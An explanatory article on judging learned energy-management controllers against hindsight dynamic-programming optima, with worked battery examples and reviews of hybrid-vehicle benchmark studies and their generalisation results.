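# Learned controllers judged against an offline optimum: what the comparison proves once they are deployed

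## What an offline optimum is and why it is missing in operation

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a machine or process into actions. It might decide how much power a hybrid car takes from its engine, when a household battery charges, or whether an aircraft climbs or descends. Engineers traditionally wrote such rules by hand or derived them from the physics of the system. A learned controller is a rule, usually a neural network, that an algorithm has fitted to data or to a simulation. In reinforcement learning, the best-known method of this kind, the algorithm tries actions, scores the results and adjusts the rule to favour actions that score better.

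*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual formal setup. A controller, or policy, maps the current state of the system to an input. An objective function measures how well the task is done, and constraints specify the states and inputs that the system must avoid. The controller and system form a closed loop because each action changes the next measurement. The survey also lists the guarantees that come with each family of methods. For model-free reinforcement learning, which uses no knowledge of the system's dynamics, it lists "none intrinsic". Evidence that such a controller works therefore has to come from outside the training method, and one common source is a comparison with an oracle.

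An oracle is a procedure that returns the optimal action or cost but requires information, time or a model that is unavailable in operation. After a drive or a trading day, an engineer can use the full record of speeds or prices to compute the hindsight optimum, which is the lowest cost that any sequence of actions could have achieved on that record. Researchers on hybrid vehicles, for instance, report a learned controller's fuel use as a percentage of this optimum.

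### Working backwards from the last step

The standard way to find the optimum is dynamic programming, which rests on one recursion:

V_t(s) = min over a of [ c_t(s, a) + V_{t+1}(f_t(s, a)) ]

Here s is the state (for a battery, its charge), a is an action, c_t(s, a) is the cost of taking that action at step t, and f_t(s, a) is the state that follows. V_t(s) is the lowest total cost from step t to the end. V is zero after the last step because no costs remain. The computer calculates V at the last step for every possible state, then uses those values for the step before, and so on back to the start. It then goes forwards once from the starting state, choosing the best action at each step.

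Suppose a battery holds 1 kWh, starts empty, loses no energy and can charge or discharge 1 kWh an hour. The learned rule is to buy when the price is below 25 cents and sell when it is above. The table gives the recursion for two four-hour days, with the sign reversed so that each entry is the most money the battery can still earn from that hour on.

| Hour | Day A price | Empty | Full | Day B price | Empty | Full |
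|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 50 | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| 4 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 90 | 0 | 90 |

On day A the learned rule buys at 10 cents, sells at 30, buys at 20 and sells at 40, earning the optimum of 40 cents. An engineer who tested the rule only on day A would report that it matches the optimum. On day B the price never falls below 25 cents, so the rule never buys and earns nothing, while the optimum earns 70 cents. Prices alternate between low and high on both days, and a threshold of 55 cents would have earned the full 70 on day B. The rule had been fitted to the price level of its training days, and testing on day A alone could not reveal this.

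### Three reasons the oracle is missing

The recursion for the battery starts from the price in hour 4, which is unknown when the first decision must be made. Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues (2022), in *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs*, faced the same problem in cloud computing, where an operator assigns virtual machines to servers without knowing which requests will arrive next. They computed hindsight-optimal decisions on recorded requests and trained a policy on them. They point out that the planner itself cannot serve as the policy, because the whole sequence of requests cannot be observed when the decisions must be made.

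A forecast can replace the missing future data, but the recursion then returns the optimum for the forecast. In *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret*, Mukherjee and Panda (2026) give an example in which a more accurate forecast lowers profit. A battery can buy at an actual price of 5 and sell at 10, with a trading cost of 4 and a legal price cap of 10. Given a forecast of 7 and 14, the battery trades and makes a profit of 1. Capping the forecast at 10 changes it to 7 and 10 and reduces the mean squared error from 10 to 2. But the predicted spread of 3 no longer covers the trading cost, so the battery stays idle and makes no profit.

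Sometimes the future is known well enough, but computing the optimum takes too long. The recursion visits every state, and the number of states typically grows exponentially with the number of variables. This growth is usually called the "curse of dimensionality" (Brown and Smith, 2022, *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs*). A battery with 100 charge levels has 100 states. Adding temperature, age and household demand, each at 100 levels, gives 100 million states for every hour of the day. A trained network avoids this computation. *Benchmarking Learning-Based Formula 1 Race Strategies* (2025) compares a reinforcement-learning agent for fuel, battery and pit stops with the solution of a mixed-integer optimisation. The agent finds the optimal pit-stop plan in less than a second, but it performs slightly worse than the optimum because it misses the fine adjustments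 of fuel and battery energy around the stops.

That comparison is exact because the optimiser and the simulator used the same equations, a condition that rarely holds outside a computer. An optimum is always calculated for a particular model, and Schoellig and colleagues note that the model used for design is rarely exact. A deployed controller runs on the real machine, with its worn parts and unmodelled friction, so the true f_t is unknown, and so is the true optimum. A score of 99% against the model's optimum shows how close the controller comes to that optimum in the model, but not how well the result carries over to the machine.

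How much a learned controller could achieve depends on why the offline optimum is unavailable in operation. If computing it is just too slow, engineers can compute it in advance for many states and train a network to copy the answers, and a perfect copy would be optimal. If computing it requires knowing the future, no controller can match it on every run, however well it is trained.

### The gap and what it contains

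The optimality gap is the controller's cost minus the optimal cost, usually expressed as a percentage of the optimal cost. Regret is the same difference in cost units. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret-Optimal Control in the Infinite-Horizon* (2023) defines it as the cost of a causal controller, which uses only past and present information, minus the cost of the best non-causal controller, which is given every future disturbance from the outset and is "physically unrealizable". *Robust Regret Optimal Control* (2023) adds that the non-causal cost is a lower bound on the cost of any causal controller. Sinclair and colleagues instead measure regret against the best policy without foresight, a much fairer comparison, so the same regret value can mean different things in different papers.

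A percentage gap also depends on what else is counted in the cost. On day B the learned rule gets none of the 70 cents available. If the same household also has a fixed bill of 2,000 cents, its total is 2,000 cents with the learned rule and 1,930 with the optimum. The gap is then under 4%, although the difference is still 70 cents.

The more serious difficulty is that the gap to the hindsight optimum mixes two quantities:

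controller's cost − hindsight optimum = (best causal cost − hindsight optimum) + (controller's cost − best causal cost)

The first bracket is the loss from not knowing the future, and the second is the loss from the controller's own error. Mukherjee and Panda prove a version of this split for a battery whose operator commits to a schedule the day before. Because profit is linear in prices, the best possible commitment is the schedule that is optimal for the average price vector given everything known that evening. The expected difference in profit between perfect foresight and that schedule is, in their words, information value "that no forecast can recover". Only the rest of the gap to perfect foresight comes from the method. Both parts are averages over many days and neither is negative, although a lucky controller can beat the best causal one on a single day.

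Not knowing the future can account for a large gap, as a battery with 1 kWh to sell shows. It can sell now at 20 cents or wait an hour, when the price will be 0 or 40 cents with equal probability. Every causal rule earns 20 cents on average, while a seller who knows the later price earns 30. Even the best causal rule therefore falls a third short of the offline optimum without making any error.

Perfect foresight can also bring almost no improvement. In an example from Sinclair and colleagues, a sailor must choose between two routes before the wind is known. With an east wind (probability 0.49), route 1 takes 100 time units and route 2 takes 1. With a west wind, they take 50 and 51. Always taking route 2 averages 26.5 time units, and perfect foresight would reduce that only to 26.0. A controller that always took route 1 would average 74.5, and nearly all of its gap to the offline optimum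 would come from its own error. Training a controller on hindsight answers could produce this error. Route 1 is the better choice in hindsight 51% of the time, so a controller that copied the most frequent hindsight answer would choose it even though it is far slower on average.

Real markets show the same spread. Le Roux-Tardif (2026), in *Price Information Is Not Enough*, simulated a battery on 939 days of French day-ahead prices. A bidder who knew only the average price for each month and hour earned 47,500 euros per megawatt-year, against 61,100 with perfect foresight, which is 78% of the optimum without any forecast of the day. The averages left out only the day under test, so they included later days, which raises the figure somewhat. In the Indian market, Mukherjee and Panda's plain regression on past prices earned about 95% of the optimum, falling 3.17 lakh (317,000) rupees short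 of the roughly 67 lakh per megawatt-year that perfect foresight would have earned. This doesn't show that the Indian forecaster is more skilful, because the batteries and price patterns differ. The French 78% is also close to the least a reasonable bidder would earn in that market, and nobody has measured the most that a bidder without foresight could earn in either.

Le Roux-Tardif's experiment also isolates the controller's own error. He gave the bidder the true prices plus random noise of 40 euros per megawatt-hour. The noisy prices still carried information, but a bidder who took them at face value ended up with about 31,000 euros, half the optimum and well below the bidder who ignored them. Since the bidder could always have ignored them, at least 16,500 euros of the shortfall was due to the decision rule.

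No fixed percentage gap counts as "good". A gap of 5% may be excellent where the future is hard to predict and poor where it is nearly certain. Judging it would require the cost of the best causal controller, which is usually as hard to compute as the controller itself. Balseiro and Brown (2019), in *Approximations to stochastic dynamic programs via information relaxation duality*, observe that in many problems perfect information is so valuable that the hindsight bound is weak. Brown and Smith describe how to move the bound closer to what is attainable by penalizing the hypothetical planner for using future information. Comparing two controllers on the same runs is more reliable, because the part of the gap that comes from not knowing the future is the same for both and cancels when one gap is subtracted from the other.

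### When conditions change

These figures describe only the runs on which they were measured. A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions under which a controller was trained or tested and those it meets in use. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, distinguish two kinds that matter for control. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between inputs and correct outputs stays the same, as when a drone's vision model learns from daylight images and is then used at night. In a concept shift, that relation changes, as when a drone's actuators slowly wear out and a learned model of its flight becomes dangerously inaccurate.

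Day B was a shift in inputs. A shift in dynamics occurs if prices stay as they were on day A but the battery ages until it returns only 60% of the energy it takes in. The rule still makes both trades, spending 30 cents and receiving 42, so it earns 12. The optimum is now to buy at 10 and sell at 40, which earns 14. An engineer who kept the old battery model in the oracle would still expect earnings of 40 cents and see a shortfall of 28, of which 26 comes from the battery's ageing and 2 from the rule's error. The engineer therefore has to update the oracle as well as the controller with the new dynamics.

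An out-of-distribution input is a single input unlike those that the training or test process would produce. Sinha and colleagues say that the field has no agreed precise definition. They add that a learned model can fail on a rare input even when no shift has occurred, because the finite training set contained too few similar inputs. In a closed loop, the controller's own mistakes also carry the system into states that a better controller would never have visited.

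An operating domain is the stated range of conditions for which a developer designs a system and someone approves it. Because people declare this range, it may differ from the region in which the learned function actually performs well, which Sinha and colleagues call its domain of competence. For example, a manufacturer could declare the 25-cent battery rule fit for prices from 0 to 100 cents. Day B would then lie inside the operating domain but outside anything the rule had learned to handle.

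### Average, bound, proof

Evidence about a controller comes in three strengths. The weakest and most common is the controller's mean gap from the offline optimum over a set of test cases. Mukherjee and Panda's comparison covers 1,158 days, with confidence intervals computed by resampling weeks. They then tested 53 later days on which 62% of the price blocks were at the legal cap. The more elaborate methods still failed to beat the simple ones, but most of their differences from the simple average of forecasts were not statistically significant. Changed conditions usually have the least data.

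A probabilistic bound also limits the average on new cases. Suppose the daily loss lies between 0 and 100 cents and an engineer has measured it on 1,000 independent days. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, then gives 95% confidence that the true mean loss is no more than 3.9 cents above the measured one. This guarantee requires the days to be independent and future days to come from the same distribution. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, calls such methods brittle under distribution shift and warns that they may miss rare events. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) uses such a bound to detect shifts. It bounds a robot policy's expected cost on the training distribution and treats violations of that bound in new environments as evidence of a shift.

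A worst-case proof covers every input in a stated set, however unlikely. One counterexample refutes it, so day B alone shows that the 25-cent rule guarantees no positive share of the optimum if prices like those are allowed. Theorists call the worst such share over all allowed inputs the competitive ratio. Worst-case proofs are hard to obtain for large networks, according to the workshop report, and they too need assumptions about the environment. Designing for the worst case can also reduce performance. A controller built to minimise worst-case regret may be overly cautious when disturbances are merely random, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret-Optimal Control* notes. And a proof over a narrow set of inputs may be less informative about a year of operation than an average over that year.

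### Cheap is not the same as safe

Even strong evidence about a controller's cost does not show that it stays within its operating limits. A battery that never trades never overheats but earns nothing, while another may earn 99% of the optimum and exceed its temperature limit for one minute each summer. If the objective counts only money, the gap to the optimum does not include that violation. For this reason, *Safe Control with Minimal Regret* (2022) requires the controller to satisfy hard limits on states and inputs, separately from achieving low regret against the clairvoyant controller.

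Safety in this sense depends on future states as well as the current one. A car ten metres from a wall at motorway speed has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer avoid the crash. Schoellig and colleagues therefore define safety through forward invariant sets, which are regions within the limits that the system never leaves once it is inside. They contrast this with a looser formulation, common in reinforcement learning, that only keeps the expected sum of violations below a threshold. A controller can meet that threshold and still break a limit on any particular run.

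The oracle must obey the same limits as the controller, or the comparison will penalise the controller for obeying them. If the battery of day B must always keep half its charge in reserve for a power cut, it can no longer earn 70 cents. A gap measured against 70 cents would then include the income lost to the reserve as if it were the controller's error.

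## Hybrid vehicles scored as a percentage of dynamic programming

A hybrid vehicle has two sources of power, usually an engine and a battery, and a controller sets how much each one supplies from second to second. Engineers call this the power-split problem. An engine uses fuel efficiently only over part of its range and wastes a large share of it at low load, so driving on the battery in slow traffic and recharging while the engine is running efficiently often saves fuel. Fuel-cell vehicles have the same problem, with a hydrogen fuel cell in place of the engine.

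In the recursion for V, the state is now the battery's state of charge, the energy left as a percentage of its capacity. The action is the power of the engine or fuel cell, and the battery supplies the rest of the power the driver demands. The cost of each one-second step is the fuel burnt. The battery must also finish the trip at a required charge, normally the one it started with. Otherwise, emptying the battery would minimize fuel use on a short trip.

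Adding wear to the cost changes the best behaviour a good deal. Wang, He and colleagues (2025) trained a controller for a fuel-cell truck in *LearningEMS*, an open-source benchmark for power-split controllers, first on the price of hydrogen alone and then on hydrogen plus damage to the fuel cell. Over a half-hour test drive, the cost of the damage fell from 40.83 to 1.92 yuan. A percentage of "the optimum" therefore means little unless the paper states which cost the optimum minimises.

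### Solving a drive that has already happened

Researchers test these controllers on drive cycles, which are fixed records of a vehicle's speed for every second of a trip. Some are official, such as the WLTC, the worldwide test cycle for cars, and others come from recorded traffic. Because the whole cycle is known in advance, dynamic programming can find the hindsight optimum.

1. Calculate the power demand for every second. On a flat road it is P = v (f m g + ½ ρ C A v² + m a), where v is speed, a acceleration, m mass, g gravity, f the rolling resistance coefficient, ρ the density of air, C the drag coefficient and A the frontal area. A car with the mass and shape of a second-generation Toyota Prius needs about 14 kW to accelerate at 0.5 m/s² from 15 m/s.
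2. Divide the range of charge into a grid of levels, and the engine's power into another.
3. Set V at the end of the trip to zero for every charge that meets the requirement and to infinity for every charge that does not.
4. Go back one second. For each level of charge, try every engine power. Read the fuel use from the engine map, a table of measured consumption at each speed and torque. Calculate the battery current and the charge that results, add V at that charge, and keep the lowest total. The new charge usually falls between two grid levels, so the computer interpolates.
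5. On reaching the start, go forwards once and pick the best action at each second.

*Comprehensive Energy Footprint Benchmarking Algorithm for Electrified Powertrains* (Anwar, Vishwanath and colleagues, 2021) applied dynamic programming to ten minutes of a diesel-hybrid delivery truck's route. With 61 levels of charge and 21 ways of splitting the torque, a laptop had to try about 770,000 combinations, which took four seconds.

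The rest of the trip affects each decision only through the slope of V with respect to charge, which is the fuel that one more unit of stored energy will save later. Suppose, with invented figures, that the engine burns 1.09 grams of fuel a second to meet the 14 kW demand and 1.60 grams a second at 24 kW, with the extra 10 kW charging the battery. If a stored watt-hour will save 0.23 grams later, a second of driving on the battery uses the equivalent of 0.89 grams. That is less than running the engine at 14 kW (1.09) or at 24 kW (1.60 less 0.64 for the stored energy, or 0.96). If a stored watt-hour will save 0.30 grams, the battery option uses the equivalent of 1.17 grams and the 24 kW option only 0.77, so the engine should run at 24 kW and recharge the battery. A controller on the road faces the same choice without knowing how much fuel the stored energy will save, because that depends on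 the traffic ahead.

### How a controller can "beat" the optimum

No controller can use less fuel than the true hindsight optimum on the same vehicle model, with the same limits and the same final battery charge. A score above 100% therefore indicates a fault in the comparison.

The grid is one source of error in the dynamic programming result. Charge and engine power vary continuously, and the guarantee of optimality holds only "for a sufficiently high mesh density", according to *An ADMM Algorithm for MPC-based Energy Management in Hybrid Electric Vehicles* (2019). To check that their grid was dense enough, Gong, Xu and Lin (2023), in *Plug-in Hybrid Electric Vehicle Energy Management with Clutch Engagement Control*, refined it until extra points barely lowered the cost, and settled on 60 levels of charge and 120 of engine torque.

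That check takes much more computing time as states are added. Anwar and colleagues compared dynamic programming with an optimiser that treats charge and torque as continuous but guarantees only a local optimum, meaning a solution that no small change improves. With charge as the only state, both methods used 1.92 kg of fuel. The researchers then added gear choice, gear timing and battery temperature. Dynamic programming now took 84 minutes to compute a solution that used 1.818 kg, while the local method's solution used 1.770 kg, 2.6% less than the supposed "global optimum".

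The coarse temperature grid is the obvious explanation, but it may not be the full one. The grid had eight levels one degree apart, while in a simpler test the battery had warmed by less than a degree over the whole drive. With gears but no temperature in the problem, both methods had needed about 1.82 kg of fuel, and such slight warming can hardly save 2.6% of that. Either both methods had missed a better solution in that earlier case, or the two programs were not solving quite the same problem. With three continuous states, dynamic programming ran out of memory, and a grid coarse enough to fit produced no feasible solution.

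Grid errors are worst near the limits of what the battery can do. *On Implementation of Dynamic Programming for Optimal Control Problems* (2009) traces them to the steep rise of V at the border of the feasible region. For example, suppose a battery must finish at 60% or more, the grid levels are one percentage point apart, and the engine can add at most 0.3 points a second. One second before the end, a charge of 59.7% is still enough. But the nearest grid levels are 59%, where V is infinite, and 60%, so interpolating between them gives infinity and the computer rules out 59.7%. The same thing happens at every earlier second, so the computed optimum never lets the battery drop below 60%, although 57% would have been fine ten seconds before the end. The paper proposes a special treatment of the border that makes the optimum more accurate and also permits a coarser grid.

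Both kinds of grid error in these examples raise the benchmark's fuel use above the true optimum. A learned controller that can choose engine powers between the grid levels may then use less fuel than the benchmark.

Errors in the vehicle model are harder to spot because the benchmark and the controller share them. In Wang and colleagues' simulator, fuel use depends only on the engine's speed and torque at that instant, so a cold engine burns no more than a warm one. All roads are flat, and the main battery model simplifies ageing. Some of the resulting error cancels when one cost is divided by the other, but not all of it, because dynamic programming searches for the lowest-cost points on the map. If the model understates the cost of a point, dynamic programming will use that point whenever it can. A real vehicle could not reproduce the saving, and a network trained to copy the solution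 would learn to look for it.

A difference in final battery charge can distort the comparison much more. In *Improving Q-Learning for Real-World Control*, Abououf, Bhatti and Ahmed (2025) trained a controller for a hybrid tractor and at first rewarded it only for saving fuel. It used 0.30 gallons on a job for which dynamic programming used 1.70. The difference came from the battery, which finished at 70% charge under the learned controller and 83.6% under dynamic programming. After the researchers changed the reward to favour efficient engine operation, the learned controller also finished at 83.6% and used 1.75 gallons, 3% more than the optimum.

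If the final battery charges differ, evaluators have to choose a rate for converting the difference into fuel or money. Gong and colleagues priced electricity at 1.0 yuan per kilowatt-hour and fuel at 7.6 yuan per litre. This is reasonable for a plug-in hybrid whose owner recharges from the mains. A hybrid without a plug has to replace the energy with its engine, which uses roughly 0.3 litres of fuel per kilowatt-hour and so costs about 2.3 yuan. A controller that leaves the battery low therefore looks much better if electricity is priced at 1.0 yuan per kilowatt-hour than at 2.3.

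### A benchmark without foresight

Brown, Smith and Sun showed in 2010 how to remove most of the advantage of foresight from the hindsight optimum without solving for the best causal controller. Their method gives a planner the whole future but penalises it for using information a causal controller would not yet have. It is called penalised information relaxation because it drops the requirement that the planner be causal.

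Let w be a drive that a traffic model generates at random, C(a, w) the fuel that a sequence of actions a uses on it, and z(a, w) the penalty. The penalty must average zero for every causal controller. Then

E[ min over a of ( C(a, w) + z(a, w) ) ] ≤ lowest expected fuel use of any causal controller

On each drive, the planner chooses the sequence with the lowest penalised cost, so its penalised cost is no higher than that of any causal controller subject to the same penalty. The causal controller's penalties average zero, so its expected penalised cost equals its expected fuel use.

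The earlier choice between selling a battery's energy now and waiting illustrates the effect when restated in terms of fuel. A car would burn 100 grams without its battery. Spending its spare charge now saves 20 grams, while holding it saves 40 grams in a traffic jam and nothing on an open road, with equal probability. Without foresight, either choice averages 80 grams, while a planner with foresight averages 70. A corrected benchmark adds 20 grams to the planner's cost for holding the charge when a jam follows and subtracts 20 grams for holding it when the road is open. The planner's cost is then 80 grams whatever the traffic and whichever action it takes. A controller that averages 84 grams is 20% above the ordinary hindsight optimum but only 5% above the corrected benchmark.

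In practice the penalty comes from an estimate W of the remaining cost. At each step the planner pays

z_t = E[ W_{t+1} | information at step t ] − W_{t+1}

which is positive when foresight has led it to a future that is cheaper than expected. If W is exact, the bound equals the best causal cost. A rough W gives a weaker bound that is still valid. In the example, halving the penalty and the credit to 10 grams gives an average of 75, between the hindsight figure of 70 and the attainable 80.

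This benchmark requires a probability model of traffic, which a single official cycle does not provide. Researchers would have to generate many drives and solve the penalised problem on each one. The bound applies only to the traffic in the model, so it is not guaranteed to hold if real driving differs. The vehicle studies discussed here all use plain dynamic programming instead, so their gaps still include the performance lost by not knowing the future.

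### LearningEMS on familiar roads

Wang and colleagues built simulators for three vehicles: a second-generation Prius with a 1.54 kWh battery, a 4.5-tonne fuel-cell truck and a 6.2-tonne tracked vehicle with a 60 kWh battery. They compared ten methods. Dynamic programming served as the optimum, and model predictive control planned over the next ten seconds. The other eight were learned controllers. One was a network trained to imitate dynamic programming's answers, six used reinforcement learning, and the last, conservative Q-learning (CQL), learned from data the researchers had saved while training one of those six.

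The scores divide dynamic programming's cost by the controller's cost. A score of 80% therefore means a cost 25% above the optimum, not 20%.

In the first experiment, the researchers trained and tested each controller on the same drive cycle. The imitation network did best overall, scoring 96.7% of dynamic programming in the Prius, 98.1% in the fuel-cell truck and 95.1% in the tracked vehicle. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, was far less consistent. In the Prius it scored 81.6% on the old European test cycle, 75.5% on the WLTC and 95.8% on a cycle recorded in the city of Guiyang, while in the truck it reached 97.5%. The two algorithms that could choose only from a fixed list of actions did worst in the tracked vehicle, at 81.6% and 84.0%, where the list had only 20 combinations of engine speed and torque.

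The predictive controller had a perfect forecast of the next ten seconds, which no real car has. It scored 95.2% in the Prius and 95.7% in the tracked vehicle. In the Prius, the imitation network did better with no forecast than the predictive controller did with a perfect one. This result is less impressive because the network had trained on the dynamic programming solution for that same cycle, and its inputs included trip length and duration. If these measured the distance and time so far, they gave its exact position in the cycle, and the network could have memorised what came next. Wang and colleagues labelled it an "overfitting" network and called for tests under new conditions.

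### LearningEMS on unfamiliar roads

The second experiment included such tests for the Prius and the truck. Wang and colleagues trained the reinforcement-learning controllers on more than 1,000 km of driving and tested all eight learned controllers on three cycles per vehicle not used in training. They left out the tracked vehicle because they had too little real driving data for it. Every controller scored above 80% on every cycle. Of the 48 combinations of controller and cycle, 28 scored lower than in the first experiment and 16 scored higher.

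The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning can produce a general policy fit for new driving scenarios, and that efficiency did not deteriorate significantly except with the imitation network, which did worse on five of the six cycles. Averages over the three cycles for each vehicle support this conclusion.

| Controller | Vehicle | Same cycle (%) | Unseen cycles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
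| Imitation network | Prius | 96.7 | 93.9 |
| Imitation network | Fuel-cell truck | 98.1 | 94.5 |
| PPO | Prius | 84.3 | 83.5 |
| PPO | Fuel-cell truck | 97.5 | 97.1 |
| CQL | Prius | 93.3 | 93.6 |
| CQL | Fuel-cell truck | 95.2 | 95.4 |

The imitation network's gap to the optimum in the truck roughly tripled, from 1.9% to 5.9%, while CQL held steady in both vehicles. PPO's average in the Prius was also stable, but its scores on two driving cycles changed considerably. Its score on the WLTC rose from 75.5 to 80.7%, which is better evidence of poor training in the first experiment than of generalisation. Its score on the Guiyang cycle fell from 95.8 to 88.1%, so the extra fuel roughly tripled, from about 4% to 13%, which would matter to someone who drives mostly in Guiyang.

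The count of 28 against 16 is weak evidence in either direction. Even if the 44 changes were independent, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about one time in ten, and they are not independent, since eight controllers share each cycle. The six cycles total 102 km and a little over two and a half hours of driving. Wang and colleagues picked them from the same pool of urban, suburban and motorway driving that supplied the training data, and vehicle mass, battery condition and road gradient never changed. The experiment therefore tests a modest shift in speed patterns and no shift in dynamics. The Ohio State truck study in the next section also takes a learned controller off its training routes.

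Some of the scores depend on the benchmark's final battery charge. Wang and colleagues generally handled this well by pairing each controller with a dynamic programming run that ended at almost the same charge. In the one mismatched pair, on the Guiyang cycle, a reinforcement-learning controller called TD3 finished at 42% charge and its benchmark at 48%, which gave TD3 a score of 93.0%. Finishing at a higher charge takes more fuel, and correcting for this at the rate found in the other benchmark runs on that cycle lowers the score to roughly 89%.

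The benchmark's results on the WLTC are also odd. Its cost rises from 0.919 to 0.953 as the final charge goes from 50.8 to 58.5%, but another two points of charge raise it to 1.016, about seven times as much per point. A grid error or a different target charge during the drive could produce this jump. The three highest scores on this cycle, between 94.3 and 95.1%, all belong to controllers measured against the 1.016. If the cost had kept rising at its earlier rate, they would have scored about 90%, below the controller that now ranks fourth with 93.4%.

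All of these results come from simulation. Wang and colleagues transferred a trained PPO controller to the kind of hardware that engineers use to develop vehicle control units, and its fuel-cell power and battery charge closely followed the original simulation. This shows that the network still works when moved from one computer to another. The vehicle was still simulated, so the test could not show how a real engine, battery or driver would have behaved differently.

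LearningEMS also lacks a simple hand-written rule as a comparison, which would help show whether a controller's gap to dynamic programming grows on a new cycle because the controller fails to generalise or because foresight is worth more there. Gong and colleagues included such a rule. They trained their plug-in hybrid's controller on repeated WLTC drives and tested it on a European and a Chinese cycle. When the battery started at 80% charge, the controller's gap to dynamic programming grew from 6.6% on WLTC to 9.85% and 10.08% on the new cycles. The rule's gap stayed at about 16%, so the controller's saving over the rule shrank from 8.3% to a little over 5%. When the battery started at 30%, the controller's gap rose only from 3.9% to 4.68% and 4.30%, and its saving over the rule grew from 4.1% to about 5%. Trip length may explain the difference. With a well-charged battery, the best rate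 of discharge depends on how far the car still has to go, and the controller's inputs (speed, torque demand and charge) do not include that distance.

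## A hybrid truck on routes it was not trained on

The unfamiliar cycles in LearningEMS came from the same pool of driving as the training data. Jaleel, Rownak and colleagues at Ohio State University tested a larger change in *Sequence Aware SAC Control for Engine Fuel Consumption Optimization in Electrified Powertrain* (2025). They trained controllers for a simulated heavy truck on one motorway cycle and then ran them on two others, one of which demands almost twice the peak power.

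The truck is a 36-tonne series hybrid, so only an electric motor turns the wheels and the engine just drives a generator. The generator delivers at most 240 kW and the motor draws up to 400 kW, so at full power the battery must supply the difference. The battery holds 324 kWh, about 200 times as much as the Prius battery in LearningEMS. It starts at 85% charge and should finish at 15 to 18%, so the controller's main task is to use the stored energy at the right rate.

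Every second, the controller receives the battery's charge, the distance travelled and the power the motor needs, and sets the engine's speed and torque. The reward falls with fuel use, rises slightly if the charge is between 15 and 18%, and drops if the charge goes below 15% or above 85%. The 15% minimum is therefore only a penalty during training, and nothing enforces it afterwards.

The researchers trained three kinds of network with the same reinforcement-learning algorithm, soft actor-critic. The feedforward network received data from only the current second. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), which keeps a memory of earlier inputs, received the last ten seconds. The decision transformer, built on the architecture behind language models, received the last hundred seconds.

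### Near the optimum on one route

The training cycle was HFET, the US government's highway fuel economy test, repeated ten times for a drive of 130 minutes. On that drive the transformer came within 1.8% of dynamic programming, the GRU within 3.16% and the feedforward network within 3.43%.

Jaleel and colleagues then ran the same agents on two new drive cycles. US06 Highway is a six-minute cycle of aggressive driving, which they repeated 21 times. The HHDDT cruise cycle, designed for heavy diesel trucks, lasts 34 minutes, and they repeated it five times. The agents' performance fell by more than 20% on both. The researchers don't give separate figures for these runs or say whether the 20% refers to fuel alone.

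The training drives were all the same, each starting at 85% charge and lasting ten cycles, and the distance input gave the agent its exact position. An agent could therefore have memorised the route, like the imitation network in LearningEMS.

### Retraining on varied drives

The researchers trained the agents further, randomly choosing for each drive the starting charge (45 to 85%), the number of cycles (one to ten), and a factor between 0.5 and 1.5 that multiplied the power demand throughout. The factor is a crude stand-in for a heavier load, a headwind or a hill. The researchers then tested the retrained agents from a starting charge of 85%.

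| Drive | Controller | Final charge (%) | Miles per gallon | Fuel economy against the optimum (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HFET | Dynamic programming | 15.55 | 23.71 | |
| HFET | Feedforward | 15.81 | 20.73 | −12.57 |
| HFET | GRU | 15.10 | 21.07 | −11.14 |
| HFET | Transformer | 15.38 | 21.68 | −8.54 |
| US06 | Dynamic programming | 16.44 | 4.63 | |
| US06 | Feedforward | 14.67 | 4.27 | −7.72 |
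| US06 | GRU | 15.63 | 4.43 | −4.24 |
| US06 | Transformer | 17.58 | 4.04 | −12.69 |
| HHDDT | Dynamic programming | 16.45 | 21.83 | |
| HHDDT | Feedforward | 17.29 | 18.82 | −13.81 |
| HHDDT | GRU | 15.59 | 19.04 | −12.80 |
| HHDDT | Transformer | 15.23 | 20.75 | −4.93 |

Retraining improved results on the new drives, where every agent is now within 14% of the optimum, but worsened them on the original drive, HFET. The transformer's shortfall there grew from 1.8% to 8.5%, and the feedforward network's from 3.4% to 12.6%.

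The study's abstract gives the 1.8% figure and then reports that the "generalized" agents did well on unseen cycles, but the two results come from different agents. The agents that came within 1.8 to 3.43% of the optimum failed on the new routes. Those that coped with the new routes were 8.5 to 12.6% below the optimum on the routes they were trained on.

Part of a retrained agent's loss on the routes it was trained on may come from missing information. The agent isn't told whether a drive will last one cycle or ten, while dynamic programming is given the whole drive in advance. But this difference probably explains only a little of the loss. Even without this information, an agent could run on the battery until the charge is low and then run the engine at an efficient power. Dynamic programming also left the engine idling at the start of the HHDDT drive.

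### Why US06 was still outside the training range

Power demand peaks at 217 kW on HFET and at 394 kW on US06. Multiplying HFET demand by 1.5 raises its peak to about 325 kW, so even the retrained agents never trained on the top 70 kW of US06 demand. The generator alone could have covered every peak on the unscaled training cycle, but at the US06 peak the battery must supply at least 154 kW, however little charge it has left. At demands above those in training, the network's output is an extrapolation, and training never corrected its mistakes there.

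Peaks last only seconds, too briefly to drain a 324 kWh battery. The sustained load matters more, and the published fuel economy allows a rough estimate of it. A gallon of diesel contains about 38 kWh. Abououf and colleagues, at the same university, give a peak efficiency of 42 to 44% for a tractor engine of similar power, so after generator losses a gallon yields about 15 kWh of electricity. With the standard cycle lengths, this implies that dynamic programming ran the engine at an average of about 30 kW on HFET and 200 kW on US06. The hardest drive that the varied training could produce (ten cycles at 1.5 times the power, starting from 45% charge) needs only about 160 kW.

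An agent that had learned engine settings sufficient for its training drives would therefore run the battery down on US06. The feedforward network finished with the battery at 14.67% charge, below the 15% floor. The shortfall is only about 1 kWh, but the penalty in the reward did not prevent it. A backup rule that takes over before the charge reaches the floor could prevent it.

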